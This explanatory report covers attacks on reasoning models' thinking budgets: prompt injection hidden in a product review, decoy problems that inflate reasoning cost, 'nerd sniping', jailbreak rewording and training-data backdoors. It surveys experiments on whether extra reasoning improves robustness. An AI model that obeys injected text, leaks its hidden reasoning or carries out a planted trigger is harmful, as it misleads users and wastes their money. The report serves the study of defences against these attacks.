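# Attacks that manipulate a reasoning model's thinking budget

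## Thinking budgets and how an input can disturb them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning models, the o1 series, in 2024, and Anthropic and Google now sell their own. Providers often hide the trace from the user. Its length varies from request to request because the model adjusts its reasoning to its input. An attacker who can write part of that input can try to make the model reason too little, reason about the wrong thing, or reason for so long that the expense and delay cause harm.

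How much a model reasons can affect its security as well as the quality of its answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that models resisted many attacks better when they reasoned more. To the extent that this holds, the reasoning trace is part of a model's defences, and an attacker can get around those defences by tampering with the trace.

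### How the input shapes the trace

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it picks each token in the light of everything before it. A reasoning model does this in two stretches. It writes the trace, generates a marker that closes the trace, and then writes the answer, with the trace now part of the text that it builds on. Let x be the input, z₁ to zₙ the tokens of the trace (the closing marker included) and y the answer. The probability of a given trace and answer is then

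p(z, y | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · … · p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁) · p(y | x, z)

The trace ends when the model generates the closing marker, so its length n is not a setting in this formula. At each step, the chance of generating that marker depends on the input x and the reasoning so far. Changing x therefore changes how long the trace is likely to be. It can also change the content of the trace, and so the answer, while n stays the same.

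Models learn in training when to stop reasoning. OpenAI's models use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to learn to refine their reasoning, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that the reward is often an automatic check on the final answer. Such a check doesn't specify how long the reasoning should be, so the model has to learn from practice how much tends to help on each kind of problem.

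OpenAI says in its developer guide that a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (the tokens of the trace), depending on the complexity of the problem. Even when nobody interferes, the length of the trace only loosely matches the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which reasoning models generated up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary.

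### Who sets the budget

The term "thinking budget" refers both to how much reasoning a model is allowed to do on a request and to how much it does. Several parties help set the limit, but none of them fully controls how much reasoning the model does.

A developer who calls a model from a program chooses a level of effort, such as low, medium, high or max. ChatGPT users make a similar choice with a slider that runs from Instant to Extra High, with a separate Pro option on some plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The chosen level is the requested effort. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* calls effort "soft guidance" that "doesn't guarantee a token count". Within the chosen level, the model decides whether to reason about a given request and for how long.

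A separate router can also intervene before any reasoning starts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each request either to a fast model or to a reasoning model. OpenAI listed the signals it used: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as the words "think hard about this" in the prompt. For GPT-5.1, the programmer Simon Willison worked out from OpenAI's announcement that one model could determine when to think and another how hard, while a router chose between the two. OpenAI has since limited the effect of a request's wording in places. In an earlier version of the ChatGPT help page, it told Plus and Pro subscribers that asking for harder thinking would not switch the level. OpenAI decides whether the wording of a request can affect the router, and it has changed that decision more than once.

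Developers used to have more direct control over how much a model thinks. Google's *Gemini thinking* documented a numeric budget of thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a "dynamic" option that left the amount to the model. For Gemini 3 and later, LangChain, a maker of software for building on language models, lists the numeric budget as deprecated in favour of levels. Anthropic made the same change, and according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview return an error when a developer sends a token budget for thinking. Developers no longer have to pick a number that they had little basis for choosing, but more of the decision is now left to the model, which gives its input more influence over how much it thinks.

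According to Anthropic's documentation, whether Claude thinks on a given turn is "promptable". A short phrase in the developer's standing instructions or in the user's message can encourage or suppress thinking, and the effect can be sensitive to the exact phrasing. Anthropic presents this as a convenience, for example for an agent (a program in which the model takes many steps by itself) that needs to think when planning but not when handling routine confirmations. Its advice concerns text from the developer and the user. Experiments are needed to determine whether text from a stranger's web page has the same effect.

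The developer still has one firm limit, a cap on total output. The cap counts the trace and answer together and reserves no room for the answer, so a long trace can use it up. OpenAI warns that the developer may then be charged for a request that ends before any visible text appears. Researchers who need an exact trace length use budget forcing. They cut the trace off at a limit and have the model answer from the reasoning so far, or they prompt it to continue where it would have stopped.

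### Requested, used and useful reasoning

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the effort someone requested, the number of tokens the model then used, and how many of those tokens it used on the part of the task that matters.

A model's token use can diverge from the requested effort without any attack. An easy question at high effort may take fewer tokens than a hard one at low effort. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort governs not only the reasoning trace but also how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before checking in with the user.

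OpenAI and Anthropic both report the number of tokens used with each response, but there is no such count of useful tokens. To estimate it, somebody has to read the trace and judge which passages advanced the task. The customer usually cannot do this, because OpenAI does not return the text of the trace and Anthropic returns a summary or nothing. A developer who sees 20,000 reasoning tokens on an invoice cannot tell whether the model was reasoning carefully or making no progress. Budget forcing does not help, because it fixes how much the model writes but not what it writes about.

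### One request, three attacks

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to summarise a web page of reviews for a child's car seat. A rival seller has hidden an instruction in one of the reviews: tell the reader that the manufacturer has recalled the seat. This is prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that the model reads and that its user did not write. Zaremba and colleagues built a test of much the same shape, in which a model answers a question from a web page while instructions planted in the page push it to output a fixed word. To get the car seat right, the assistant has to notice that the sentence about the recall came from a review and not from the shopper, and leave it out. Say that this takes an undisturbed trace of 400 tokens, followed by a summary of 200. (These figures, and those below for the same example, are invented.)

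In a shortening attack, the input makes the model reason less than the task needs. For example, a seller adds text that makes summarizing for a shopper look like a job requiring no thought. The assistant's reasoning trace shrinks to a line or disappears, so it doesn't check where the instruction came from, and the shopper reads about a recall that did not happen. The reply arrives faster than usual and costs less, so neither the wait nor the bill makes the shopper suspicious. The first named attack of this kind is "Think Less", from OpenAI researchers.

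A diversion attack makes the model spend its reasoning on something irrelevant, so that its answer becomes wrong or unsafe. Here the seller surrounds the instruction with a distraction, perhaps a quarrel among reviewers over how to average the star ratings. The assistant may still write 400 tokens or many more, but nearly all of them concern the averages, and the false recall gets through as before. A monitor that only counted tokens might not detect anything unusual. OpenAI's researchers call luring a model into this sort of unproductive reasoning "nerd sniping".

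A prolonging attack makes the model reason far longer than needed, and the harm is the added cost or delay. The seller can do this without a false recall. A common method is to add a decoy problem to the input, a harmless but laborious task that takes up the model's reasoning. If the assistant works through the decoy for 20,000 tokens and then writes an accurate summary, its output rises from 600 tokens to 20,200, about 34 times as much, and the summary is no more useful to the shopper. Because the summary is accurate, an evaluation that scored only the summary would not detect the attack.

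The harm in the first two cases is a wrong or unsafe answer, and in the last it is cost and delay, but the two kinds can overlap. If the developer of the shopping assistant has capped output at 5,000 tokens, the cap limits the bill, but the decoy uses up all the tokens and the shopper gets no summary.

Published surveys divide the field along other lines. Wang and colleagues split "reasoning length attacks" into overthinking and underthinking. This groups a decoy that only costs money with a distraction that ruins the answer, although the two have different victims and would need different remedies. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only excessive output. It separates two forms of prolonging, one in which the text stays on the task and ends normally, and one called "unbounded drift", in which generation falls into loops and may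 not end by itself.

### Where the attacker stands

The rival seller is a third party who writes content that the model reads. The seller cannot set the model's reasoning effort, usually cannot see the reply or the token count, and may not know which model will read the page. But the page stays up for every assistant that visits, and someone other than the seller bears the consequences.

A user who attacks the model has far more control over the attack, because users write the request themselves, see the reply and can try again. They typically want an answer that the provider's rules forbid. If the product offers an effort slider, such a user has little need for an attack that shortens the model's thinking, since they can choose the lowest setting. The attack matters more where the developer has fixed the effort and relies on it as a safeguard.

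The last kind of attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself to plant a backdoor, a change in behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Wang and colleagues describe one backdoor that makes a model skip its reasoning and immediately give a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues list others that prolong the trace. Planting a backdoor takes access that a reviewer of car seats does not have. But an attacker with that access need not search for wording that disturbs the model, because the tampered training makes the model respond to the chosen trigger.

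### Who pays

When an attack prolongs a model's thinking, who bears the loss depends a good deal on the pricing plan. The plan matters little when an attack corrupts the answer, because the loss then falls on whoever relies on that answer.

| Attacker | Who pays under per-token pricing | Who pays under a flat subscription |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user, on their own account; the developer, if the user comes through the developer's app | The provider, until the user's allowance runs out |
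| A third party who writes content | The account that sent the request | The provider in computation; the subscriber in allowance |
| Someone who tampered with training | Every account whose requests contain the trigger | The provider, and every subscriber whose requests contain the trigger |

Under per-token pricing, OpenAI and Anthropic both charge for reasoning tokens as output, including those the customer never sees. In a sample usage record from Anthropic, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking, or about 90 per cent. The bill can grow further when a model works in a loop with tools, because the output cap applies to each request and not to the whole job. Anthropic also charges for earlier thinking again as input on later turns if it stays in the conversation, so a trace inflated by a decoy can keep costing money after the page is closed.

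An attack that prolongs thinking doesn't raise the bill of a user on a flat subscription, but it could use up their allowance. According to an Anthropic tutorial, usage limits on Claude's subscription plans are measured in tokens, and thinking counts toward them. ChatGPT also limits thinking, and OpenAI may continue the conversation with another model once a subscriber reaches the limit. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance to an older model at medium thinking. A prolonging attack could therefore, in principle, leave its victim with less reasoning on later requests, though this is an inference from the published rules, not a report of an observed attack.

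The provider, meanwhile, supplies the computation and has less left for other users. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much computation reasoning would need saturated capacity and disrupted the service. No attacker was involved, and their source is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the example shows what such a failure might look like but gives little evidence of how likely an attack is to cause one.

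A defender can raise the requested effort to try to make the model safer. This protects the shopper only if the higher setting produces more reasoning tokens, the model uses them to consider who wrote the instruction, and doing so leads it to ignore the instruction. The seller cannot change the setting but can try to influence each of these steps, so it is unclear whether extra reasoning would work as a defence.

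## Experiments that raise the budget against an attack

Researchers can test whether more reasoning protects a model by repeating an attack while changing only how much the model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues did this in January 2025 with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. They varied the requested reasoning effort without training the models on the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect. Many defences make a model worse at ordinary work, but higher reasoning effort usually makes it better, so the only drawbacks of using it as a defence would be slower and more expensive responses.

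Most of their results are two-axis maps of the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. One axis shows how much compute the defending model spends on reasoning. The other shows the attacker's resources, which may be the length of the attacking text, the number of tries or the number of planted instructions. The maps include the attacker's resources because a defence that stops a weak attack may do nothing against a stronger version of the same one.

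### Sums, tags and web pages

In the simplest tests, the model had to add two numbers, multiply them, or solve a problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. (The numbers have two digits according to the paper's text but four according to its figure captions.) The prompt included an instruction to ignore everything between two tags, where the attacker could write anything. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These tasks are artificial, but each has one right answer and one clear rule, so there is no ambiguity about whether an attack worked.

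One attack filled the space between the tags with examples of a model giving the answer the attacker wanted. This "many-shot" attack exploits language models' tendency to continue a pattern. In another, a second language model wrote an attack, read a description of how the target responded, and tried again, up to 25 times. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. In both cases, attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of resources the success rate fell towards zero as the target reasoned more.

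When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a little extra compute at first made the attack more successful, and only further increases made it less so. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because a model with almost no room to reason cannot carry out the attacker's instruction.

A harsher test gave the attacker access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers don't have. Instead of words, the attacker inserted "soft tokens", lists of numbers that take the place of the model's internal representations of words, and adjusted them step by step to make the wrong answer more likely. More reasoning still helped the model resist on nearly every task, but attacks with enough soft tokens worked at every level of compute tested.

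The web-page test is the closest to the example of the shopper and the car seat. As the model reasoned more, planted instructions to output a fixed word stopped working in most settings, even when the page contained many of them. The same happened when the model read a series of web results with the planted text in the last one. However, the attacker could only add instructions to the page. An instruction to output an irrelevant word is easier to recognise as planted than a false recall notice in a product review, so these results may overstate how well reasoning would protect the shopper.

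### Forty human attackers

Because people often devise more inventive attacks than automated methods do, Zaremba and colleagues had forty red-teamers (people hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it) try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of requested effort. The red-teamers did not know which level they were attacking, and the researchers randomised the order. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and replayed each prompt at the other four, so they tested each level on 80 prompts that had succeeded at other levels.

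| Requested level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but about the same number at each of the three levels in between. Each average is based on only 20 successes, and the table gives no margins of error. The success rate of transferred attacks fell up to the third level and then barely changed.

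The transfer figures are also biased, because nobody replayed a prompt at the reasoning level where it was found. The prompts replayed at the lowest level had all worked against a model reasoning more, while those replayed at the highest level had all worked against a model reasoning less. This difference could explain some of the fall from 36% to 19%. Extra reasoning made attacks more laborious but didn't prevent them, since a skilled person still got through at the highest level after about 23 attempts on average.

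### Why harmful requests gain less

When the attacker is a user seeking forbidden information, the results depend on how freely the attacker can reword the request. The StrongREJECT benchmark combines harmful requests with known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's rules. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 jailbreaks to each of 60 requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its responses. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more.

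They then let an attacking model rewrite the requests however it liked. The attacking model succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Early on, it typically tried removing the malicious purpose. For example, a request for help with plagiarising undetected can become a question about how plagiarism has gone unnoticed in the past, which a teacher might reasonably ask. The target model's rules may allow it to answer that question, but the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request and recorded a successful attack if the information was relevant.

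Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the model followed its rules but was graded against different ones. This is plausible, since no amount of reasoning should make a model refuse what its rules permit. However, they base this on a reading of sample responses and did not regrade all of the responses under OpenAI's own rules. Their conclusion also offers limited reassurance about misuse, because the attacker gets the information either way.

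The paper names four conditions that a model must meet to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, such as data and instructions, and tell whose instructions take priority.
2. Rules exist that state what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows those rules.
4. The model can apply them to the case in front of it, including cases unlike any in its training.

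More compute helps with the fourth condition. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but cannot make up for a vague or missing one. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt meets the first three conditions by marking the untrusted text with tags and including a sentence that tells the model to ignore it. With a rewritten misuse request, the second condition is not met, because the rules do not clearly forbid the request.

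Later work points to another reason why reasoning may do little here. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

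Ri and colleagues also cut traces short and generated several answers from each fragment, because a prediction alone does not show that the trace has no effect. After the first fifth of a trace, the answers almost always agreed on whether to refuse, and making the models reason past their natural stopping point did not change this. When they switched thinking off, 70 to 97 per cent of prompts kept the same outcome. Thinking made none of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied more with both kinds of request, and the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, refused more.

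If a model has largely decided whether to refuse or comply before its reasoning trace begins, a bigger budget is unlikely to change that decision, even where the rules are clear. This need not hold for every model. OpenAI's o1 models improved on StrongREJECT with more compute, so their reasoning must have affected some refusals.

### Fixing the length of the trace

OpenAI published little about how it varied its models' compute, and outsiders could not inspect the traces. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the basic experiment on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ran three tests, using budget forcing to set trace lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

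The first test measured resistance to prompt injection. Each of 500 prompts contained a task, a passage to work on, and a stray question inside the passage, such as what books are made of. The model passed if it did the task and ignored the question. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the stray questions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In the second test, a user tried to make the model reveal a secret passcode from the developer's instructions. QwQ-32B kept the passcode secret about 60% of the time at first, rising to 80% as the budget grew. The third test used 450 harmful requests in 45 categories, and the budget made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000.

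Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to their prompts, which explicitly told the model not to follow instructions inside the data or reveal the passcode. A longer trace gave the model more opportunity to notice and follow those rules. This fits OpenAI's account, in which compute helps a model apply a rule it already has.

The gains are hard to generalize to live attacks for two reasons. First, the researchers took the attacks from existing datasets, and no attacker adapted to the larger budgets. Second, the starting budget of 100 tokens is so low that the trace may end before the model has finished restating its instructions. Part of the rise could therefore be recovery from an unnaturally short trace, and developers who let the model decide how long to reason would not see that part.

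### When the trace itself is scored

These results count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues also scored the traces, counting a failure whenever a trace contained what the attacker wanted, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, robustness fell as the budget grew, reversing the earlier trend. On the injection test, the robustness of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. The model also became much worse at protecting the passcode, and the reasoning models' robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40%.

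A short calculation shows why length matters here. Suppose that at every position in the trace, whatever the model has written so far, there is a chance of at least p that the next token is one that the attacker wants. The chance of avoiding such a token at one position is then at most 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it at all L positions is at most (1 − p)ᴸ. It follows that

P(at least one such token in L) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

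If p = 0.0001, the bound for a trace of 100 tokens is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. For 16,000 tokens, it is about 80%.

The bound does not require the tokens to be independent, but it does require the risk to stay at p or above throughout. Real traces may not meet this condition. Once a model has dismissed a stray question and is working on its task, the chance that it returns to the question may be practically zero. The total risk still cannot fall as the trace grows, because written tokens stay in the trace, but it could level off far below 100%.

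The bound also doesn't apply to the final answer, because the model can leave out what the trace contains. A trace that repeats the passcode while concluding that it must stay secret would count as a failure under this scoring, even if the user never saw the trace. A longer trace can therefore make a model's answer safer while making the trace itself riskier.

How much a risky trace matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who injects instructions usually wants to change the answer, so a bad sentence in the trace is of little use to them. Someone who wants a passcode or dangerous instructions can read them in the trace if the provider shows it. Hiding the trace helps, but attackers in a public red-teaming competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

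Hiding the trace also doesn't help when a model can act while it reasons, for instance by calling a program that sends a message, because the action takes effect regardless of the final answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could write tool calls in their traces. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, avoided unsafe calls every time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. These models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning, so the experiment only roughly approximates products with that ability.

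### Whether the model can read what it was given

A model cannot apply a rule well to an input it has misread, and OpenAI's image tests suggest that extra reasoning does little to fix such mistakes. The tests ran a version of o1 with vision on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with small changes designed to fool Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the photographs fooled o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest level of compute shown.

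McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It holds that extra compute helps more when the components of the attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. In one of their examples, a vision model with no special protection described an altered photograph of a water bird as a person swimming. When the researchers gave that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to choose a label, it picked "seashore" with both a small and a large thinking budget, because the description didn't mention the bird.

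To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared three related vision models that differed mainly in how much adversarial training (training on attacked examples) they had received. LLaVA-v1.5 had none, FARE-LLaVA a little and Delta2-LLaVA a great deal. An attacker with full access to the model changed the image's pixels step by step until the model gave a false answer, for example that a football was a cube. As a crude form of extra compute, the researchers stated the truth in the prompt up to five times and told the model to trust the text over the image. With large changes to the image, the average number of steps Delta2-LLaVA withstood rose from 25 with no repetitions to 63 with five. The average rose only from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5.

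When the researchers limited the changes to a quarter of that size, which kept the images closer to ordinary photographs, FARE-LLaVA gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. The hypothesis predicts this, but each average has a standard error of about seven steps. Repeating a sentence also lengthens the prompt rather than the reasoning trace, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reasoning.

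Two further tests on Attack-Bard involve actual reasoning. In one, the researchers asked models to write out their thoughts before choosing a label. On the altered photographs, FARE-LLaVA's accuracy rose from 56% to 65.5% and Delta2-LLaVA's from 62% to 73%. LLaVA-v1.5 rose from 38% to 44.5%, which McDonald and colleagues count as no benefit because it missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. But with 200 photographs, the test can't clearly distinguish that 6.5-point gain from FARE-LLaVA's 9.5. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points.

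The other test used budget forcing on InternVL 3.5, a vision model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image helped little until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, after which longer reasoning gave a significant gain. Some versions trained differently were more robust from the start but gained little from longer reasoning, so robustness from training does not always make extra compute more useful. They suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement in these versions.

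The hypothesis also fits OpenAI's soft-token results less well. The soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the size of the model's ordinary word representations, about as unlike the training data as an input can be, yet more reasoning still helped. One possible reason is that the soft tokens left the rule and the arithmetic problem intact, whereas an altered photograph damages what the model has to read. An independent measure of how close an input is to the training data could settle the question, but McDonald and colleagues have none and infer closeness from the amount of adversarial training and the size of the attack.

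### Tests on models from 2026

An injected instruction in plain English is close to what language models see in training, so RICH would predict that extra compute helps against it. The benefit is small on a current model. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections, moving it on to harder targets as it improved. The trained model then attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of requested effort on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 test cases in which an agent does everyday shopping, coding and personal tasks. The attacker had up to ten attempts at each case.

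| Requested effort | Success in one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

The attack succeeded in about 27 fewer of the 560 cases at high effort than at low. Overall attack success also fell with effort on a second benchmark, AgentDojo. On the coding tasks in AgentDyn, however, single attempts succeeded slightly more often at high effort than at low. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker only against medium effort. An attacker trained against high effort might succeed more often at that level and shrink the gap further. The table also compares results by requested effort and doesn't show how many more tokens Terra used at the higher settings.

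The type of attack may explain why this result differs from OpenAI's web-page test, where attack success fell to zero in most settings. The trained attacker had switched from ordering the model to abandon the user's task to presenting the injected action as part of that task. The model then has to work out who wrote which instruction, which is the first of the four conditions, and OpenAI's researchers did not claim that compute helps with that.

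Changing the model affected the attacker's success rate far more than changing the reasoning effort. The same attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and in 7.3% against GPT-5.6-Sol, a more expensive model in the same family. This comparison favors Sol because the attacker had trained against Luna and Terra but not Sol.

Other comparisons from 2026 are smaller or less direct. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) compares sarvam-105b, an Indian model, with and without thinking. Injections succeeded in 7 of 24 cases without thinking and in 4 of 23 with it. Thinking appeared to help in the pilot phase and to hurt slightly in the follow-up, so the results are compatible with no effect.

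Some developers use a separate model to screen inputs for attacks, and reasoning does not seem to help there either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested as a screener had a lower F1 score with thinking switched on. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The thinking budgets were small (1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude, and low effort for the GPT models), so longer reasoning might still help.

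Extra compute looks least dependable when the attacker has corrupted the training data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) planted unwanted behaviour in reasoning models and then varied the thinking budget. A model trained to insert advertisements did so about 80% of the time at every budget. Another, trained to reason from a false concept, partly corrected itself as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens. This cut the attack's success by 12%, but the error returned at 4,096 tokens and above. More reasoning also improved both models' performance on their ordinary tasks, so good results there would not have revealed that the attack still worked.

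### A budget that the defender sets

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers set the budget and the attacker tried to succeed without changing it. The attacker could have changed the budget under requested effort, though not under budget forcing, but few attacks apart from OpenAI's "Think Less" test were designed to do so. The experiments therefore measure how much a defender gains by choosing a higher setting. They do not show that a longer trace is safer than a shorter one at the same setting, and in OpenAI's data unusually long traces were often associated with higher attack success.

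## Observational evidence on reasoning length and attack success

The length of a trace varies even at the same requested effort, and Zaremba and colleagues checked whether this variation was related to attack success. At each requested level, they compared the 5% of runs that used the most compute with runs that used the median amount. Attacks succeeded more often on average in the top 5% at every level except the lowest. They plotted the gap but gave no figures for it in the text.

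The higher attack success in the longest runs seems to contradict the budget sweeps, in which most attacks succeeded less often as the requested effort rose. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that in these runs the model was trapped in unproductive loops, so the extra tokens didn't help it resist. In this analysis, they only observed how long the model reasoned and whether the attack worked, so the results can't show that the long reasoning caused the failures.

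### Averages and individual inputs

More compute can make a model safer on average while making it less safe on some inputs. Suppose that doubling the thinking budget cuts attack success from 10% to 2% on 90 inputs and raises it from 10% to 40% on ten others. (These figures, and those in the table below, are invented.) The average falls from 10% to 5.8%, so the larger budget would look safer in a budget sweep. An attacker who could tell the inputs apart would use only the last ten and succeed four times as often as with the smaller budget.

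The outlier analysis doesn't establish that such inputs exist, because it compares runs on different inputs. A budget sweep compares the average chance of attack success on the same inputs at a given trace length and at twice that length. The outlier analysis compares some inputs with others, each at the length where the model happened to stop. Models tend to reason longer about harder inputs, so the two groups probably differ in difficulty as well as length.

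The table shows how misleading this can be. A model processes 100 attacked inputs, 95 easy and 5 hard, first with its normal thinking budget and then with twice that budget.

| | 95 easy inputs | 5 hard inputs | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, normal budget | 500 | 5,000 | 725 |
| Attack success, normal budget | 2% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Tokens, doubled budget | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,450 |
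| Attack success, doubled budget | 1% | 10% | 1.45% |

Doubling the budget halves attack success on every input. But with either budget, attacks succeed ten times as often in the longest 5% of traces as in the median trace, because the longest traces come from hard inputs. Someone who saw only trace lengths and outcomes might cap traces at 2,500 tokens to protect the model. If halving the budget doubles attack success, this cap would raise the success rate on hard inputs from 20% to 40%.

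Looping could produce the same data. If all 100 inputs were equally hard and the model happened to get stuck on five of them, the observed rates could still be 2% and 20%. In that case, a cap on reasoning length would save tokens and might even make the model safer.

A third possibility is that the attack both lengthens the trace and succeeds more often, without the added length contributing to its success. Zaremba and colleagues found that most of their attacks hardly changed how much the models reasoned, but some, including attacks using soft tokens limited to the size of ordinary word representations, made the traces longer. Obeying the attacker can also take extra tokens, for example when the attacker wants the model to multiply the correct answer by seven.

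### Separating difficulty from looping

Researchers could hold difficulty fixed by running the same attacked input hundreds of times at one requested effort and comparing the long runs with the short ones. If long runs on the same input were no more likely to fail than short ones, differences between inputs would explain the original result. Zaremba and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt, so they may already have the data for a rough version of this test.

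If long runs still failed more often, looping would be only one possible explanation. A run can also make a chance error early on that causes both its length and its failure. For example, the shopping assistant might accept the false recall in the second sentence of its trace and spend the rest trying to reconcile it with the other reviews. Cutting that trace short would not help, because the assistant would already have accepted the recall.

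Researchers could test whether a model with an unusually long trace is looping or still making progress by intervening partway through. When a trace became longer than 95% of the traces on the same input, they would make copies of it, then have the model answer immediately from a random half and continue reasoning from the rest. Because the copies are identical up to that point, any systematic difference between the two groups must come from the extra reasoning. The copies that stopped would resist the attack at least as well as the others if the model was looping, but less well if the input was hard and the model was still making progress. Running the same inputs without the attacker's text would show how much of the length was due to the attack.

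In budget-forcing experiments by Wu and colleagues, longer reasoning traces did not make the final answers less safe, which is evidence against the idea that length alone causes failures. But the experiments made every trace long and did not study the few that become long on their own, which is where loops would be.

### Reasoning models compared with other models

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared models trained to reason with models that were not, using three pairs of open models. They tested the models with garak, a tool that sends attacks to a model and checks the responses. They used 35 probes, each a particular attack or set of related attacks, and sampled each one three times per model.

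The reasoning models were much more vulnerable than the others to two kinds of attack. Tree-of-attacks, an automated method that develops many candidate prompts and discards the weak ones, succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against the others. Adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a request to make the model comply, succeeded 29.9% of the time against the reasoning models and 7.7% against the others. Across all the probes, however, the reasoning models were slightly less vulnerable, with a success rate of 42.5% for attacks on them and 45.5% for attacks on the others.

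The direction of that overall gap depends on how the probes are weighted. Seventeen of the 35 probes are versions of a single role-play jailbreak, so they account for nearly half of the average, while tree-of-attacks and suffixes have one probe each. If the seven attack categories are weighted equally, the published figures average 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the others. The study therefore gives little reason to think either group is safer overall.

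The results also differ between the pairs. Each cell in the table lists the attack success rate against the non-reasoning model first and against the reasoning model second.

| Attack | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Coder → QwQ | Llama 3.3 → Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-attacks | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Suffix | 0% → 47.4% | 0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0% |
| Prompt injection | 52.0% → 52.6% | 68.1% → 54.1% | 82.0% → 68.0% |
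| Requests for malware | 89.5% → 64.2% | 88.6% → 61.7% | 75.1% → 70.6% |
| Malicious web code | 37.2% → 0% | 13.3% → 10.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% |

The Llama pair reverses both main results. Nemotron, the reasoning model, was much less vulnerable than Llama 3.3 to tree-of-attacks prompts and suffixes, so learning to reason does not always make a model more vulnerable to these attacks. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Nemotron has some defence that the other reasoning models lack.

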